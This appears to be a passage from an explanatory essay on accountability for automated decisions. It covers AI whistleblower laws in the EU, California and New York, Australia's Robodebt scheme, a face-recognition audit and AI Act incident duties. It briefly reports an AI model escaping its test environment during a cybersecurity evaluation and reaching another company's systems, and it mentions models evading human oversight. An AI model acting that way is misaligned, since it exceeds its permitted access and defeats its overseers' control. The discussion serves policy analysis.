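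But the tool covers only what the AI Office supervises. This includes general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities handle other systems, probably including the agency's fraud software. Claimants can use a separate complaints tool, but it covers the same systems, as Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains. They must also give their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

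It is doubtful how well the Directive works in practice. All 27 member states have passed laws to implement it, but none fully complies, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The European Commission has taken countries to court for implementing it late, and the court has fined some of them. As of April 2026, though, the Commission had not acted against countries whose laws were inadequate. Its assessment of the Directive's effects was due in December 2025 and was still under way in April.

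The whistleblowing authorities that run the system also see problems. Their European network, NEIWA (2026), called the Directive's impact uneven and asked for a wider scope and minimum standards for penalties. The EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and other groups, visited five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*. It found clearer laws and stronger channels, but major gaps in practice. It also warned that limiting protection to particular areas of EU law may discourage reporting, since people who aren't sure a problem is covered may keep quiet.

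### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI workers since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, found only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

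Any employee of these companies can report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. For example, they could tell the state's attorney general that a large developer had made false statements about its safety measures. Covered employees, a smaller group responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition only covers incidents that happen in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

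Some of the law's rules for internal channels are stricter than the EU's. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous channel and monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior officers must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except for reports that accuse them. If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

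Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, director or officer. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions and found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 had limited protection to covered employees and restricted what they could report. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had backed the earlier version and criticised the amended one.

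The statute protects reports that a company's activities "pose" a danger, so a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything happens. The newspaper therefore also overstates the limits of the law when it writes that employees generally have no protection until someone has been hurt. The main difficulty is judging the size of the risk, because an employee must have reasonable cause to believe, though not prove, that more than 50 people could be killed or seriously hurt. LawAI worries that this requirement will deter people from reporting.

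LawAI identifies other weaknesses. The law does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test their models for dangers. It also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even in an emergency, or stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in within 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

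### New York and Congress

New York has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects people who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, the law also covers former employees and independent contractors. A contractor who tests AI models could therefore be protected in New York but not in California for giving the same warning.

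New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to disclose their safety measures. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that the proposed version had its own employee protections, but the San Francisco Public Press says that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law instead. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, anonymously if they wished. Her appeal did not single out any company, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

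The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector workers have protection for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors, and most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. Congress has been considering three proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025 | Protect AI employees who report illegality or a "substantial and specific" danger | Not passed |
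| Amendment to the yearly defence bill, proposed by Grassley and Senator Chris Coons in June 2026 | Give nearly the same protection and include contractors | Not law |
| Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft | Include whistleblower protection among many other AI rules | Still a draft |

The defence bill looked like the best chance of a vote, because Congress passes one every year. By mid-October, the full House of Representatives had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

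### Must the danger be illegal?

These laws differ most over whether they protect a worker who reports something dangerous but legal. The table shows how the competing rules apply to four warnings, assuming the person reporting has reasonable grounds.

| Warning | Protects reports of illegality only | Also protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger | SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk |
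|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects women | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A hospital's software misses most cases of sepsis | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Fraud software wrongly stops one payment in five without breaking any law | Not covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
| An AI model could escape its developer's control and kill hundreds of people | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered, for some employees |

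Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe.

Companies have understandable reasons to want narrower rules. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and trade secrets could get out. A detailed description of a model's weakness would also help an attacker. LawAI points out that California does not require the authorities who receive these reports to keep them confidential, which makes the worries about trade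 secrets and security more reasonable.

A rule about danger is also vaguer than one about illegality. An investigator can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a company could spend months answering a mistaken prediction. *More on SB 53*, a critical article in the newsletter Out of Control, says the law's whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant general protections. But those general protections cover only reports of illegality.

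Supporters of wider rules reply that the law usually changes more slowly than the technology, and that an engineer should not need a lawyer's opinion before warning the government. The standard they want, "substantial and specific danger", has been in the federal law for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, even if no one has broken a law.

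The wider rule seems better to me, with limits on who may receive a sensitive report rather than on who may make one. Contractors who test a model often know the same secrets as the employees they work with, so excluding contractors does little for secrecy. Requiring confidentiality from the regulator would do more. The EU does this by forbidding authorities to use or disclose trade secrets from a report beyond what the follow-up needs. Requiring reasonable grounds already removes protection from reckless reports. Honest mistakes remain protected, but they are worth accepting when the alternative is silence about a real danger.

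Even the wider rule would leave out many of the harms that automated decisions cause. A person who wrongly loses a benefit may fall behind on the rent, but a court might not call that a danger to public health or safety. The EU's Directive instead covers acts that break a rule and acts that defeat its purpose without breaking it. This could help someone who reports a benefits system that technically complies with the law, but only in areas the Directive lists.

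### The caseworker, the recruiter and the nurse

SB 53 protects people at the companies that build the most powerful models, and supporters of the federal proposals mostly describe those proposals as doing the same. Most people who see automated decisions go wrong work elsewhere and have to rely on general law, under which protection varies by job.

Nurses have some of the best protection. New York's Section 741, a separate law for health-care employees, does not require them to prove a danger to the public, as a New York State judge explained in *Hawkins v. David A. Hidalgo MD PC* (2019). A nurse who told a supervisor that sepsis software was putting patients at risk could rely on it. But the employee must have complained to someone. In the same case, the judge rejected part of a Section 740 claim because the employee had not reported the behaviour to a supervisor or a public body. In the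 EU, the Directive's list includes both public health and product safety.

Whether a recruiter is protected for reporting a hiring tool depends on whether the reported conduct breaks a law. In New York City, a recruiter could report an employer for using a hiring tool without the required bias audit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes a patchwork of laws in other states that may help if the employer's conduct violates another state law. In the EU, the Directive would not cover a recruiter who reported that software was rejecting older applicants, because employment discrimination is not on its list. The AI Act's duties for hiring software would fill part of this gap from December 2027.

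A caseworker's legal protection depends on the employer. A US federal caseworker can report a substantial and specific danger, but one employed by a state or county has to rely on that state's law. The caseworker at the invented agency would struggle, as the analyst would, to connect a wrong suspension to a rule on the EU's list.

Caseworkers may also not think of themselves as whistleblowers. An official who believes that the software keeps flagging honest people will probably mention it to a supervisor, who may not write it down. When a report reaches the wrong member of staff, the Directive requires authorities to forward it promptly and unchanged. The agency could give its supervisors the same instruction, so that the seven-day deadline applies to informal remarks too.

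## What happens after a problem is found?

Software that wrongly stops payments will keep doing so until somebody with authority switches it off, even if a supervisor has forwarded a caseworker's warning and an investigator has confirmed it. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years on a method that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme began.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

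The Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their wages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found it neither fair nor legal. The Commission describes the scheme's method in the overview of its findings, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights.

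Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she then spent on benefits. The system would spread her A$26,000 in earnings evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It would then flag all 13 of her reports as under-reported income and calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, officials compared tax and welfare records only to choose about 20,000 files a year to check by hand. Robodebt initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and recipients had to disprove debts up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

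### What officials knew, and when

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. By early 2017, the two departments together had evidence on all five parts of a complete claim: individual cases, a pattern, harm, its cause, and who knew.

| Date | What the evidence helped to establish | Why the scheme continued |
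|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Cause: in a test, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those calculated by hand | Human Services was under pressure to find savings |
| February 2015 | Who knew: a briefing signed by the minister mentioned that the law would have to change | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Cases, pattern and harm: the press reported wrong debts and a suicide, and 99,404 people had averaged debts | Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the method was not new |
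| From March 2017 | Cases and cause: tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected only the debts in those cases |
| August 2018 | Who knew: outside solicitors advised that the method was not permissible | Officials left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | Who knew: the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it two months later |

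The 2014 test was good evidence of cause because officials had calculated the same debts in two ways. The two amounts differed in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. The test is described in a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Social Services obtained its first legal warning at about the same time. The Law Society Journal reports that the Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. But Social Services passed on its objections in January 2015, and Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft.

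Staff who dealt with recipients could see the errors. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, feared that the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, was being misled. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Taylor emailed Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income. Her account contradicted what ministers were telling the public. Taylor retired that July. The royal commission later found that Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, The Northern Daily Leader reported.

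The tribunal rulings should have been harder to ignore. One of the first came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Human Services complied with such rulings case by case but did not change its method. It also did not ask for an appeal, which would have let a higher level of the tribunal settle the question. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them.

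The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave him new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort, but did not give him the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave it to him but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. In April he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years, so the inquiry helped keep the scheme running. He might have reached a different conclusion if he had obtained his own legal advice or recalculated a random sample of debts from payslips.

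Human Services had paused the online system that January, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). But it used the pause to improve how the system worked for recipients, and restarted the system after the Ombudsman's report.

Two recipients finally forced a change by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought the Solicitor-General's opinion, which led the government to settle the second case and accept a court declaration that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

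### Since the Royal Commission's report

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times (Wong 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*).

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former minister, Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and there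 was not enough other evidence.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS puts the robodebt scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September the government was planning a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

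### Does naming companies make them fix their products?

Companies that sell software can lose customers, whereas welfare recipients could not take their claims to another department. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied what happened after Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017 the auditors tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, using photographs of members of parliament chosen to balance sex and skin tone.

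That December the auditors sent the companies their paper with the company names removed. They published the names in February 2018. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
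|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

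IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, which suggests that it influenced them. But the study cannot show how much of their improvement the audit caused. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, may have improved just as quickly, but nobody had tested them in 2017. The auditors did not choose the companies at random, and the named companies may already have been working on new versions, since IBM released its update only 66 days after receiving the paper. To measure the effect of naming, researchers would need to test many companies first and then name a random half of them.

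The reported size of an improvement also depends on who measures it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

### Duties to act under the EU's AI Act

Three provisions of the AI Act require organisations to respond when a high-risk system goes wrong:

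| Provision | Who must act | What triggers the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think that the system does not meet the Act's requirements | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Suspend its use, and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay |
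| Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | Report it to the national authority |

Providers have two days to report a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and 15 to report most other incidents, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). They can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

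The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This could seem to conflict with the duty to correct the system immediately, but a deployer can switch the system off and keep a copy, which protects people without destroying evidence.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). If the benefits agency's software unlawfully discriminated against group Y, the provider might have to report it. An ordinary mistake that left a claimant unable to pay the rent probably would not count as a serious incident.

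The main weakness is that the organisation is the first to decide whether it has a reason to act. Human Services defended Robodebt for years, and an equally confident deployer would see no reason to suspend its software. None of the three provisions requires anyone to tell the claimants or repay them. The duties also might not bind the benefits agency until August 2030.

### Disclosure in the United States

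As of September 2026, no US federal law required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Other laws cover some incidents. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people if certain personal data about them leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety.

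California's SB 53 requires companies that train the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

These rules concern security, investors and catastrophes. If the benefits agency were American and its software wrongly stopped one payment in five, none of them would normally require the agency or its provider to tell anyone.

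### A response at the benefits agency

An agency can set its own procedure before anything goes wrong. Suppose a caseworker reports on 1 June that the fraud software keeps flagging honest people. The agency could respond in six steps:

1. Record the caseworker's report. It provides a few examples and a reason to look further. It can stall if a supervisor treats it as grumbling and never passes it to the investigator. The Royal Commission recommended that managers have a set process for reviewing and answering staff feedback.

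2. Freeze the deletion of logs. The investigator does this the same day, so that nobody can lose the evidence by accident or on purpose. If the agency normally deletes logs after six months, each day's delay destroys the records of about 20 suspensions. This step can stall if the provider holds some of the logs and refuses to cooperate.

3. Reopen a random sample. Ten officials who each check four files a day can finish 200 in a week. If they find 39 mistakes, in line with the earlier estimate of 19.5%, the true error rate is probably between 14% and 25%. The agency now has a rate instead of a few examples. Managers may argue about what counts as a mistake, so the investigator should define it beforehand. They may also correct the 39 files and stop there, as Human Services did after the tribunal rulings.

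4. Test for a disparity. The log already shows that the software flags group Y more often. To find out whether more of those flags are also wrong, the officials may need to reopen about 250 files from each group. This should not delay the next step, because the overall error rate may be reason enough to act.

5. Decide whether to pause. On 15 June the results go to a named person, such as the chief executive, who must either pause the suspensions or explain in writing why not. The agency could agree in advance to pause if the error rate is probably above 10%. Officials would still investigate flagged claims, but the payments would continue in the meantime. Each month, about 117 honest people would keep their income, and about 483 correctly flagged people would also be paid until an official reached their file. A chief executive with a savings target may therefore want to wait for more evidence.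 A deadline makes it harder to wait indefinitely. After the 2018 solicitors' advice stayed in draft, the Royal Commission recommended that officials either finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not.

6. Notify the people affected. The agency writes to all 7,200 people it suspended in the past year, explains the problem, and reopens their files without waiting for them to apply. If it relied on applications and only a tenth of the estimated 1,404 wrongly suspended people came forward, about 1,260 would get nothing back. Ten officials would need about 180 working days to check every file, so they should start with people who are still without payments. Letters alone will not reach everyone. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, and the agency may need to telephone people or ask local charities to help find them.
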